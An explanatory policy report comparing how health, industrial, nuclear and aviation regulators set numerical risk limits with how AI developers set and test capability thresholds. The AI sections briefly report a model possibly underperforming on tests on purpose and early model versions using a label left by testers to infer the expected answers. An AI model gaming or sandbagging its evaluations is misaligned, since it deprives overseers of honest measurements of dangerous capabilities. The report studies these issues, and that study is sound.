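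Parliament had less opportunity to examine the regulations than it would a bill, because the government used secondary legislation. A committee of both Houses warned that the regulations made "unusual or unexpected use" of the underlying law, according to UK Parliament. Two campaign groups, Global Justice Now and Just Treatment, began legal action. In *Prescription Drugs*, health minister Merron (2026) assured Parliament that there should be "a high bar" for changing the threshold again. The government has nonetheless continued to bring NICE closer to its economic policy, and in July 2026 the two agreed on goals for how NICE should support growth.

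### What the higher threshold buys

NICE expects the higher threshold to let it recommend three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines each year, on top of the 70 or so it recommends now. Pharmacy Business' *Government green signal for UK-US pharmaceutical trade deal* reported that by early April NICE had recommended a drug for brain cancer and another for stomach cancer under the new range. Patients who receive such drugs may benefit a great deal, which is why Claire Anderson, president of the Royal Pharmaceutical Society, welcomed the change.

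Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, argued that the increase would bring no additional benefit to the population as a whole and would "just make healthcare more expensive". The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025) quotes both women. Gainsbury's argument is strongest for medicines NICE would have approved anyway, because the NHS may now pay more for the same treatment. It is weaker for those that companies would otherwise have kept out of the UK. The journal found that manufacturers had been abandoning a growing share of NICE's assessments, and that cost-effectiveness was probably one reason.

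Cross and colleagues estimate that the deal will cost the NHS in England an extra £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and lead to about 229,000 additional deaths, because less money will be available for other care. They rely on later versions of the research behind the £12,936 estimate, and Claxton is an author of both. The health department uses these estimates in its own impact assessments, so it can't easily dismiss them. But in estimating deaths, Cross and colleagues assume that the NHS receives no extra money to pay for the deal, and they don't subtract deaths that the new medicines prevent. Their estimate also covers all the extra spending under the deal, not just the part caused by the higher threshold.

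Ministers have mostly discussed the short term, and put the cost at around £1 billion over the current spending period. The Office for Budget Responsibility projected about £3.3 billion of extra spending on new medicines between 2025–26 and 2028–29. If the Treasury provides this money, the NHS will not have to cut other services to pay for the medicines, though the Treasury could have used the money to expand those services instead.

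On 19 November 2026 the ABPI, which represents the companies that receive the higher prices, published an estimate that the higher threshold could benefit 15,000 patients a year (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). The estimate covers only the patients who gain and doesn't measure how much they gain. If each gained a month of healthy life, the total would be 1,250 QALYs a year; if each gained a full year, 15,000. To know whether the NHS as a whole produces more health, one would also need to know the extra cost and how much health other patients lose.

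### When poor health gets a new value

NICE made another change in 2026 that affects which medicines pass, whatever the threshold. Patients in clinical trials often describe their health with a questionnaire called EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The new version offers five levels of severity for each, up from three. NICE also adopted new values, based on a new survey of the public, for turning the answers into QALYs.

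Suppose the public comes to see a state of poor health as less bad, so its value rises from 0.4 to 0.5, while a better state stays at 0.8. The table shows how this affects two hypothetical medicines. The first costs £32,000 and gives patients two more years of life in poor health. The second costs £24,000 and gives them two years in the better state instead of the poor one, without extending their lives.

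| | Old values | New values |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine that extends life | 0.8 QALYs, £40,000 per QALY | 1.0 QALY, £32,000 per QALY |
| Medicine that improves quality of life | 0.8 QALYs, £30,000 per QALY | 0.6 QALYs, £40,000 per QALY |

With a limit of £35,000, the first medicine now passes and the second fails, although their prices and effects on patients have not changed. Life in poor health counts for more under the new values, so extending it is worth more, but curing the illness adds less.

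This helps to explain why critics of the change seem to contradict each other. Cross and colleagues expect NICE to credit new medicines with larger benefits than before. Lamb (2026), writing for the ABPI in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve patients' lives without extending them. The change can increase the benefits credited to some medicines and restrict access to others.

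NICE had changed its measure before. Like many public bodies, it discounts future benefits, counting them for less than present ones. In 2011, after public criticism of a provisional decision against a drug for a rare childhood bone cancer, it allowed a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3.5 per cent for some treatments with very long-lasting effects. A healthy year 30 years away counts as 0.36 of a QALY at the higher rate and 0.64 at the lower one. For a benefit that far in the future, the change had a larger effect than raising the threshold from £30,000 to £50,000 would have had.

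NICE did not discuss the discount rate with a panel of citizens until several months after changing it. The new questionnaire became part of the negotiations with the United States. USTR's text lists adopting the questionnaire, alongside the higher threshold, as a way for Britain to pay more for new medicines, although the questionnaire will lower the price NICE considers acceptable for some of them.

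## Safety regulation: how tolerable risks of death are set

NICE can refuse a drug that would help a patient, because it compares that patient's gain with what other patients would lose. Safety regulators make similar comparisons when they decide how much a company should spend on preventing accidents. But many also hold that nobody should face more than a certain risk of death, however much other people would gain from the activity.

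In Britain, the limit on tolerable risk of death is 1 in 10,000 a year for someone who lives near an industrial plant. American nuclear regulators aim for about 1 in 2 million a year for a reactor's neighbours, and aviation authorities allow one in a billion per flight-hour for a single type of catastrophic failure. The three figures measure different things and come from different calculations.

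### Britain's three bands

In 1986 Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast. He found that the public had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety, and recommended that the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE published a first version of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988, invited comments on it, and published a new version in 1992. Before Layfield's report, people in the field had tended to leave the size of industrial risks to experts. According to the 1992 version, some experts said openly that most people only wanted to believe there was no risk, and that public discussion would provoke objections.

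The scheme has three bands. Above an upper line, a risk is intolerable, and the operator has to reduce it or stop, except in rare cases. Below a lower line, a risk is broadly acceptable, and the regulator doesn't usually ask for more. Between the lines, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk for the sake of some benefit and expect someone to keep reducing it, whereas people who accept a risk are willing to take it more or less as it is.

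| Yearly risk of death | What it marks | HSE's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper line for workers | The most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper line for the public, from any one large plant | Ten times stricter than for workers, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station | A later inquiry proposed it, and new stations could meet it |
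| 1 in 1,000,000 | Lower line | About the risk of being electrocuted at home |

HSE based the first figure on the most dangerous common jobs, such as mining at the coalface, roofing and offshore oil work. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced a risk of death above about 1 in 1,000. For the public, HSE thought it "clear" that the limit should be at least ten times lower, but gave no calculation for the factor of ten. That limit happened to match the rate of traffic deaths, which HSE noted afterwards.

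The third figure came from Michael Barnes, a barrister who held the inquiry into another proposed nuclear station, at Hinkley Point. HSE adopted it for new nuclear stations partly because it was "broadly achievable and measurable", but kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general. Barnes also proposed that the average risk to workers at a plant should be no more than 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a limit because the average depends on whom the operator counts. If 100 workers each face a risk of 1 in 2,000, an operator who adds 300 office staff with no exposure brings the average down to 1 in 8,000 without making anyone safer.

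The measure also treats all deaths alike. HSE estimated that someone who dies of a cancer caused by radiation typically loses about 15 years of life, compared with about 35 for someone who dies in an accident. Counting deaths therefore makes nuclear power look worse, relative to other industries, than counting years of life would.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In 2001 HSE extended the scheme to the other industries it regulates. By then, few employers came near the upper limits. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) gives yearly death rates of about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, and says that the limits "rarely bite". These rates are averages, and the most dangerous jobs, on which the limit of 1 in 1,000 was based, have higher ones. Still, HSE did not lower the limit as work became safer, so most of the pressure to reduce risks has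 to come from the ALARP rule.

An ordinary cost-benefit test requires a safety measure only if it is worth at least what it costs. ALARP is stricter because it lets an operator refuse a measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people live near a chemical works and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. A new valve would halve the risk for 20 years, preventing an average of 1,000 × 0.000005 × 20 = 0.1 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the valve is worth £200,000. If it cost £300,000, an ordinary cost-benefit test would not require the company to fit it, but ALARP probably would.

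British courts have understood "reasonably practicable" in roughly this way since a 1949 case about a miner's death. The law sets no ratio of cost to benefit above which a cost is grossly disproportionate, so the regulator and the operator can agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether the valve is required.

In most cases nobody does this calculation. HSE expects companies to follow recognised good practice whatever the estimated risk. For example, if good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be there even if someone uses the machine for only five minutes. Risk estimates matter more for new or poorly understood hazards, where there is no good practice to follow, but these hazards also have the least data for an estimate.

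HSE calls its figures guidelines for use with common sense, and says it wrote the 2001 document to explain its own decisions rather than to tell companies what to do. Industry still uses the document widely. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues object to how people use such targets.

### Accidents that kill many people

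A limit on each person's risk does not limit how many people can die at once. A plant with ten neighbours and a plant with 10,000 neighbours can both keep each neighbour's risk of death below 1 in 10,000, even though an explosion at the second could be a national disaster.

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed limiting how often a reactor accident could be allowed to happen according to how much radioactive iodine it would release. Regulators later set similar limits based on the number of deaths. Plotting the maximum allowed frequency (F) against the number of deaths (N) gives an FN curve, which slopes downwards because deadlier accidents have to be rarer.

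HSE fixed one point on such a curve. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency at a single major industrial site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. To extend the limit to other numbers of deaths, a regulator has to choose how steep the curve should be:

permitted frequency = (1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ N)<sup>a</sup>

| Deaths, N or more | If *a* = 1 | If *a* = 2 |
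|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |

With *a* = 1, an accident that kills twice as many people must be half as likely. A higher value of *a* treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as worse than twenty accidents with 50 deaths each. One reason to do this is that a very large accident can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community. But if a regulator makes companies spend heavily on preventing rare disasters, they may have less to spend on preventing the small accidents that kill more people overall.

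The point at 50 deaths comes from a political judgement about the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. HSE studied them in the 1970s and 1980s, and the operators made improvements. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE then used that judgement as a guide for other sites. Its 1992 document had given the same frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year, for an accident at Canvey Island with more than 1,500 casualties, which can include injured people.

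The installations at Canvey Island already existed, and closing them would have been expensive. HSE applies much stricter figures when a developer wants to build new homes near a chemical plant, because refusing permission costs relatively little. It advises against most significant housing developments where a resident's yearly risk would exceed 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the risk it would tolerate for people who already live near a plant.

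### The American nuclear goals

American law requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" but does not define the term. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, two official investigations urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to say more clearly how safe a reactor had to be. The Commission settled on two goals in 1986. The first is that nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The second is that its risks to society should be comparable to or lower than those of other ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

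The Commission turned "no significant additional risk" into a number by comparing it with the risks people already face. For the average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of an early death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, gives the figures that designers of new reactors now use. They imply the following calculation:

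- early death: 0.001 × 1 in 2,000 = 1 in 2 million a year
- fatal cancer: 0.001 × 1 in 500 = 1 in 500,000 a year

The Commission chose 0.1 per cent as a share low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry. It did not claim that a risk above that share would necessarily be significant. The goal also becomes stricter if other risks fall, because fewer road deaths, for example, would reduce the total from which the 0.1 per cent is calculated.

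Although the second goal refers to society, neither numerical objective limits total deaths. The Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out that the cancer objective does not depend on how many people a plant affects. The committee's 1980 trial proposal had included limits on total deaths. Unlike the final objectives, it had also given extra weight to accidents with many early deaths, by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident with 1,000 early deaths would have counted as about 4,000 (1,000<sup>1.2</sup> ≈ 3,981).

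### From deaths to reactor damage

To check a plant against these goals, an analyst must estimate how a reactor might fail, how much radiation would escape, which way the wind would blow and who could leave. Each estimate adds uncertainty, so NRC staff rely mostly on two limits that apply earlier in the chain of events. Severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large release of radiation before people nearby can evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

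The table shows how the limits relate to each other. The last probability is the early-death goal divided by the limit on large early releases, and is not an official figure.

| Event | Chance, given the previous event | Yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Severe core damage | | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large early release | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Early death of an average person within a mile | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000,000 |

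Engineers can estimate the first two frequencies from a plant's design and operating record, without knowing who lives nearby. The two limits also force operators both to prevent accidents and to contain them, since a plant with an excellent reactor but a weak containment building would fail to meet the second. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies similarly use a limit on risk to help set their capability thresholds.

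Such substitutes can change a policy by accident. In 1986 the Commission also suggested that a "large release" of radiation should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define a large release. Its staff looked for a definition for several years. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and the Commission let them stop looking.

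The goals also leave out some important harms. The Commission's 1983 draft excluded sabotage because there was "no basis for measuring" the risk. This seriously weakens the analogy with AI, where many of the feared harms involve deliberate misuse. The goals do not cover contaminated land either. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the Commission considered a policy on damage to property outside a plant, but decided only to improve its guidance on estimating costs.

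The Commission does not use even the health goals to decide whether an individual plant gets a licence. In 1990 it said that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. It uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations are adequate and whether a proposed requirement would improve safety enough to be worth considering.

### One in a billion per flight-hour

Aviation regulators based their best-known number on the industry's accident record. They wanted new aircraft to be at least as safe as existing ones, and reasoned as follows:

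1. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours.
2. Failures in the aircraft's own systems, such as its controls or electrical supply, had caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million flight-hours.
3. An aircraft might have about 100 different failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe.
4. If each gets an equal share of the total, each may occur no more than once per billion flight-hours.

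The first two figures come from experience, but the regulators assumed the third as a convenient round number. If an aircraft had 500 such conditions and each just met the limit, catastrophic failures would occur once per 2 million flight-hours, five times as often as intended. Most conditions are probably much rarer than the limit allows, so the real total may be lower. Treating the past accident rate as a suitable standard for new designs is also a value judgement.

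Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours (about 114,000 years), so engineers combine the failure rates of individual parts. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. This calculation understates the risk if a single event, such as a fire or a crew mistake, can disable both. Nuclear analysts have the same problem. At Three Mile Island, operators misread what was happening and turned off the emergency cooling system. HSE judged that human error and similar factors could make a large release up to ten times as likely.

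A limit per flight-hour doesn't limit the total number of accidents either. At one catastrophic system failure per 10 million hours, airlines would have two such accidents a year if they flew 20 million hours and ten if they flew 100 million. Nuclear analysts have sometimes started from the total instead. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, proposed limiting serious core damage to once in 10,000 reactor-years so that the American industry would have an accident like Three Mile Island no more than about once every few decades.

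### Does accepting one risk justify another?

Most of these numbers rely on comparisons with risks that people already run. The best-known defence of this approach is *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, a 1969 article in Science by the engineer Chauncey Starr. Starr argued that society finds a reasonable balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, so accident statistics can show what people find acceptable. From data on activities such as driving, flying and hunting, he concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk when they choose it themselves than when others impose it. In 1981 Starr proposed limiting the risk of death from nuclear power to about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, arguing that people normally accept such risks in daily life. HSE later chose the same figure for the public.

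The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested the idea in a 1978 study. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, surgery and bicycles. The participants thought most of the current risks were too high, and saw little relation between an activity's risks and its benefits. But they said higher risks were acceptable for more beneficial activities. Although the sample was small and unrepresentative, the results cast doubt on Starr's premise that existing risks show what people want.

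In later work, Fischhoff and colleagues argued that people choose between options, each with its own benefits, costs and dangers, rather than accepting risks in isolation. Someone may take a dangerous job because it is the only one in town, without thinking the danger reasonable. An unchanged risk can become unacceptable when a safer technology is available at the same cost. People may also object to a small risk because nobody asked them, or because they don't trust the company responsible to keep its promises. On this view, no single number can define acceptable risk for every activity.

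Much of HSE's practice fits this better than it fits Starr's theory. The regulator tolerates more risk from an existing plant than it does for a new housing estate because the alternatives differ, and it set a stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations once it knew they could meet it. HSE also warned that people may see two activities with the same chance of death differently, depending on the type of danger and how much choice they have. Its figures show that gas accidents at home killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s. That is below the lower line, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because the public was rightly angry about such deaths.

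Comparisons can still reveal inconsistencies. A company that wants to expose its neighbours to ten times the risk they face on the roads should be able to explain why.

Starr also argued that a nuclear company would lose so much money in an accident that protecting its investment could require more safety than the public would demand. He made an exception for features that protect the public but not the plant, such as a containment building or a remote site, and wanted the NRC to set requirements for these.

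### What consultation changed

HSE created its scheme because a public inquiry asked for it, and a second inquiry led to the tenfold stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations. In both cases, the public influenced the outcome mainly through the person who held the inquiry. When HSE consulted on extending the scheme to other industries, it received more than 150 responses, most of them favourable. HSE kept the 1992 figures and mainly clarified its explanations. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now licenses British nuclear sites, still used 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million for the public in 2020 guidance cited by Koessler and colleagues.

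The NRC consulted for longer before it adopted its goals. In 1981 it held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a draft for comment in 1982, revised it in 1983 and then tried it out for two years, comparing the goals with some of its past decisions to see whether they would have led to different ones. Several parts changed along the way:

| Subject | 1982 draft | 1986 policy |
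|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Area for the cancer objective | Within 50 miles | Within 10 miles |
| Risks to society | "As low as reasonably achievable" and no worse than comparable energy sources | No worse than comparable energy sources, and no significant addition to other risks |
| Core melt | Less than once in 10,000 reactor-years | No number |
| Value of reducing radiation exposure | $1,000 per person-rem, a unit of total dose | No number |

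The smaller area makes the cancer objective stricter, because people farther from a plant face less risk and would lower the average. The change came from a review by senior staff, with the advisory committee's support, rather than from a public vote or panel. The 0.1 per cent figure, which reflects the main value judgement, stayed the same throughout.

According to the NRC, the policy did not change between 1986 and August 2025. In 2001 staff proposed adding the limits on core damage and large early releases, but the Commission declined to issue the revised statement. Staff use these limits anyway, through guidance that is easier to revise than the policy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to overhaul its regulations and to reconsider the rule that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP.

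## How AI developers set and apply capability thresholds

Nuclear and aviation regulators could start from accident records and work back to a limit on each kind of failure. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so most rely on capability thresholds, which apply earlier in the chain of events leading to harm. The American limit on reactor core damage also applies before the final harm, but it is a proxy for a stated goal on the risk of death. The company frameworks of 2025 contained no equivalent goal.

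### From a danger to a decision

Most safety frameworks follow roughly the same steps, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out in detail:

1. **Name a danger.** OpenAI tracks an ability closely if there is a plausible path from it to severe harm and tests can measure it. The harm must also be new, in the sense that the tools of 2021 could not have produced it, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.
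2. **Describe a capability.** Each area has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, while one at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of danger.
3. **Test the model.** Automated tests come first, with pass marks that OpenAI chooses in advance. The company can then order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model.
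4. **Decide whether it has crossed.** Test scores inform this decision, but OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.
5. **Apply safeguards.** A model at the High level needs them before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.

Companies set thresholds only for dangers that pass an initial screening, and they disagree about which dangers should pass. OpenAI handles political persuasion outside its framework because the risk does not meet the framework's criteria. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a threshold for harmful manipulation.

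In the third step, OpenAI measures what a determined criminal could get out of a model by testing a version that rarely refuses requests and has the best available tools. The company treats the result as a minimum, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model, and a model might deliberately do worse in a test than in real use.

### Who writes the thresholds and who decides

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the risk models behind the thresholds, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision, with or without the group's advice. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process.

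Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) gives the decision whether to go ahead to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They also propose changes to the thresholds, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the board. The board and the trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if it depends heavily on a marginal risk argument, which is that rivals' models would create much of the danger anyway.

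Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers only if a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public version of the risk report leaves out important information. The trust can also ask for an outside review at other times. The reviewers publish their opinion, but they can't block a release.

At both companies, the people who recommend, make and overrule decisions all work for or oversee the business that earns money from the model. The Low Pay Commission at least gives seats to employers and workers, and ministers make the decision. Anthropic says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

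### The thresholds in words and numbers

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon. Footnotes to the higher threshold define such specialists as a group of only a few hundred or so people, and the harm as comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The lower threshold has no similar definition of "significantly".

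The company's threshold for automated AI research contains more numbers. A model can reach it in either of two ways:

- The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress is running at twice its earlier rate, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computation and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled if developers achieve about that much in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

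Anthropic compares the new rate of progress both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. A model would therefore not meet this condition if other sources of progress ran out and AI tools only made up the difference, because the overall rate would stay level. Anthropic defends this choice by arguing that progress might then continue at a steady pace, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. It also admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

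OpenAI's Critical threshold for the same danger requires either a superhuman research agent or a much larger acceleration. The acceleration route requires a model to bring about a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and developers to sustain that pace for several months. In Anthropic's example, a year at five times the usual rate would mean an improvement of 9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59,000 times.

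OpenAI's threshold therefore comes much later, but it has a firmer consequence. OpenAI says it will stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises measures such as keeping central records of all critical development work and investing in unusually strong security. It commits to delaying a model at this level only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all competitors at that level can make a strong case that their models are safe.

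Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level for automated research if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Another level applies when the use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past. These resemble Anthropic's two conditions, but use the words "comparable" and "substantially" where Anthropic uses the numbers five and two. Google DeepMind also sets earlier alert levels, so that a model should trigger a warning before it reaches the threshold.

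xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It set a limit on how the finished system behaves. The system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and to lie in fewer than half the cases in a public test of honesty called MASK.

Anyone who has the questions can check such a score, which is an advantage over a word like "significantly". But a system with very dangerous knowledge can pass by refusing to share it, and a 1 in 20 limit may not stop a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who asked in 20 different ways would have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) of getting at least one answer.

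The table sets out the reasons these companies have published for their main numbers.

| Number | What it defines | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | OpenAI's "severe harm" | A high bar directs attention to the worst risks; no reason for these amounts |
| One-fifth of the time taken in 2024 | OpenAI's Critical level for AI research | Oversight might not keep up with new risks; no reason for a fifth |
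| Twice the earlier rate of progress | Anthropic's automated research threshold | Meant to catch a runaway acceleration; no reason for a factor of two |
| Five times the cost | When Anthropic considers AI a competitive replacement for its researchers | None |
| Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | xAI's limit on misuse | None |
| Lies in fewer than half of cases | xAI's limit on dishonesty | None |

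A company can reasonably prefer a rough number to none while the science is still developing. Britain's safety regulator also set some of its limits without calculating them, but it compared them with known death rates, and critics could dispute the comparison. Anthropic has published no argument for its factor of five, so someone who thinks it should be two or twenty has no reasoning to dispute.

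The choice of definition can also change which dangers count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would count as severe under that framework but not under the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

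### How developers choose a pass mark

To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold written in words, a developer has to turn the words into test scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, shows how the company does this for biology.

For the High threshold, OpenAI usually compares the model with human specialists. On one test of laboratory problem-solving, 36 virologists answered an average of 22 per cent of the questions correctly. OpenAI set the pass mark at 31 per cent, roughly the score that separates the top fifth from the rest. It uses the same rule for two other tests, with 19 and 12 scientists, and for a fourth it uses the experts' most common answers.

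Comparing the model with experts makes the pass mark less arbitrary, but it doesn't show how the score relates to the danger. The threshold is about whether a novice could create a weapon with the model's help. A model that outscores most virologists on written questions may or may not be able to guide a beginner through months of practical work. Nothing in the threshold explains why the mark should be the top fifth of experts rather than the average expert.

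The Critical threshold, which includes helping an expert create a dangerous new pathogen, is further from anything testers can safely try. OpenAI therefore tests related skills, such as predicting how changes to a harmless protein affect its function. It says setting a pass mark for several of these tests is "difficult". For three of the four tests, it set the mark partly through internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It expects to change the marks as it learns more.

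GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four tests for the High threshold and none of the four for the Critical threshold. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The count of three depends on how OpenAI scores the many questions the model refused to answer. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model's knowledge, and this alone raised the score on one test from below the pass mark to above it.

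Test scores can also be uninformative or misleading. OpenAI has retired or plans to retire several tests because recent models score so highly that the results no longer distinguish between them. Public tests can leak into training data. On a test of known software flaws, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but remembered a different one from the past and exploited that instead. In a biology test that OpenAI has since withdrawn, early versions of the model used a label that the testers had left in the system to work out how many correct answers to expect. The final version still scored zero, but the mistake shows that a high score could have come from a careless test rather than a dangerous ability.

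### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic initially hoped it would be clear when a model had crossed a threshold. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would apply stronger safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In a later review, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue with confidence that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, because a model can know a great deal of biology without being much use to someone trying to build a weapon. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

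An invented example shows why a pass can mean so little. Suppose that one model in five could really help a novice to make a weapon, and that every such model passes a quick test. If half of the harmless models also pass, the chance that a model which passes is dangerous is:

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33 per cent

If harmless models get better at biology until 90 per cent of them pass, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or 22 per cent, which is hardly more than the 20 per cent the testers started with. Failing the test would still show that a model was safe, but few models would fail. OpenAI similarly says that some of its tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a pass doesn't establish that it has.

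Anthropic supported a more realistic test, a large trial in a real laboratory (a wet-lab trial), but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A clear result would have applied to a model that Anthropic's customers were already replacing, although a finding that an old model was dangerous would still be a strong reason to worry about a newer one.

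Anthropic has applied safeguards without waiting for proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, it activated its stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons for the relevant models. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is a sensible way for a single company to deal with doubt, since leaving a dangerous model without safeguards could do far more harm than adding them to a harmless one. The safeguards do burden some legitimate users, such as scientists whose questions they block.

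Precaution works less well for persuading others, because a government or competitor can reply that Anthropic has shown only that it is unsure. The company says this uncertainty weakened its case for industry-wide action and was one reason it rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do.

### OpenAI's "Critical" finding on Astra

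OpenAI faced the same kind of doubt about a threshold, with a much more drastic consequence. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments.

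A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

If a model reached the Critical level, the *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework described controls for the High level at length but included no standard for the Critical level. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

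OpenAI continued some work on Astra after introducing stricter security and monitoring, but paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that some training and testing of Astra met the requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
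|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, kept its largest planned training run on hold and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
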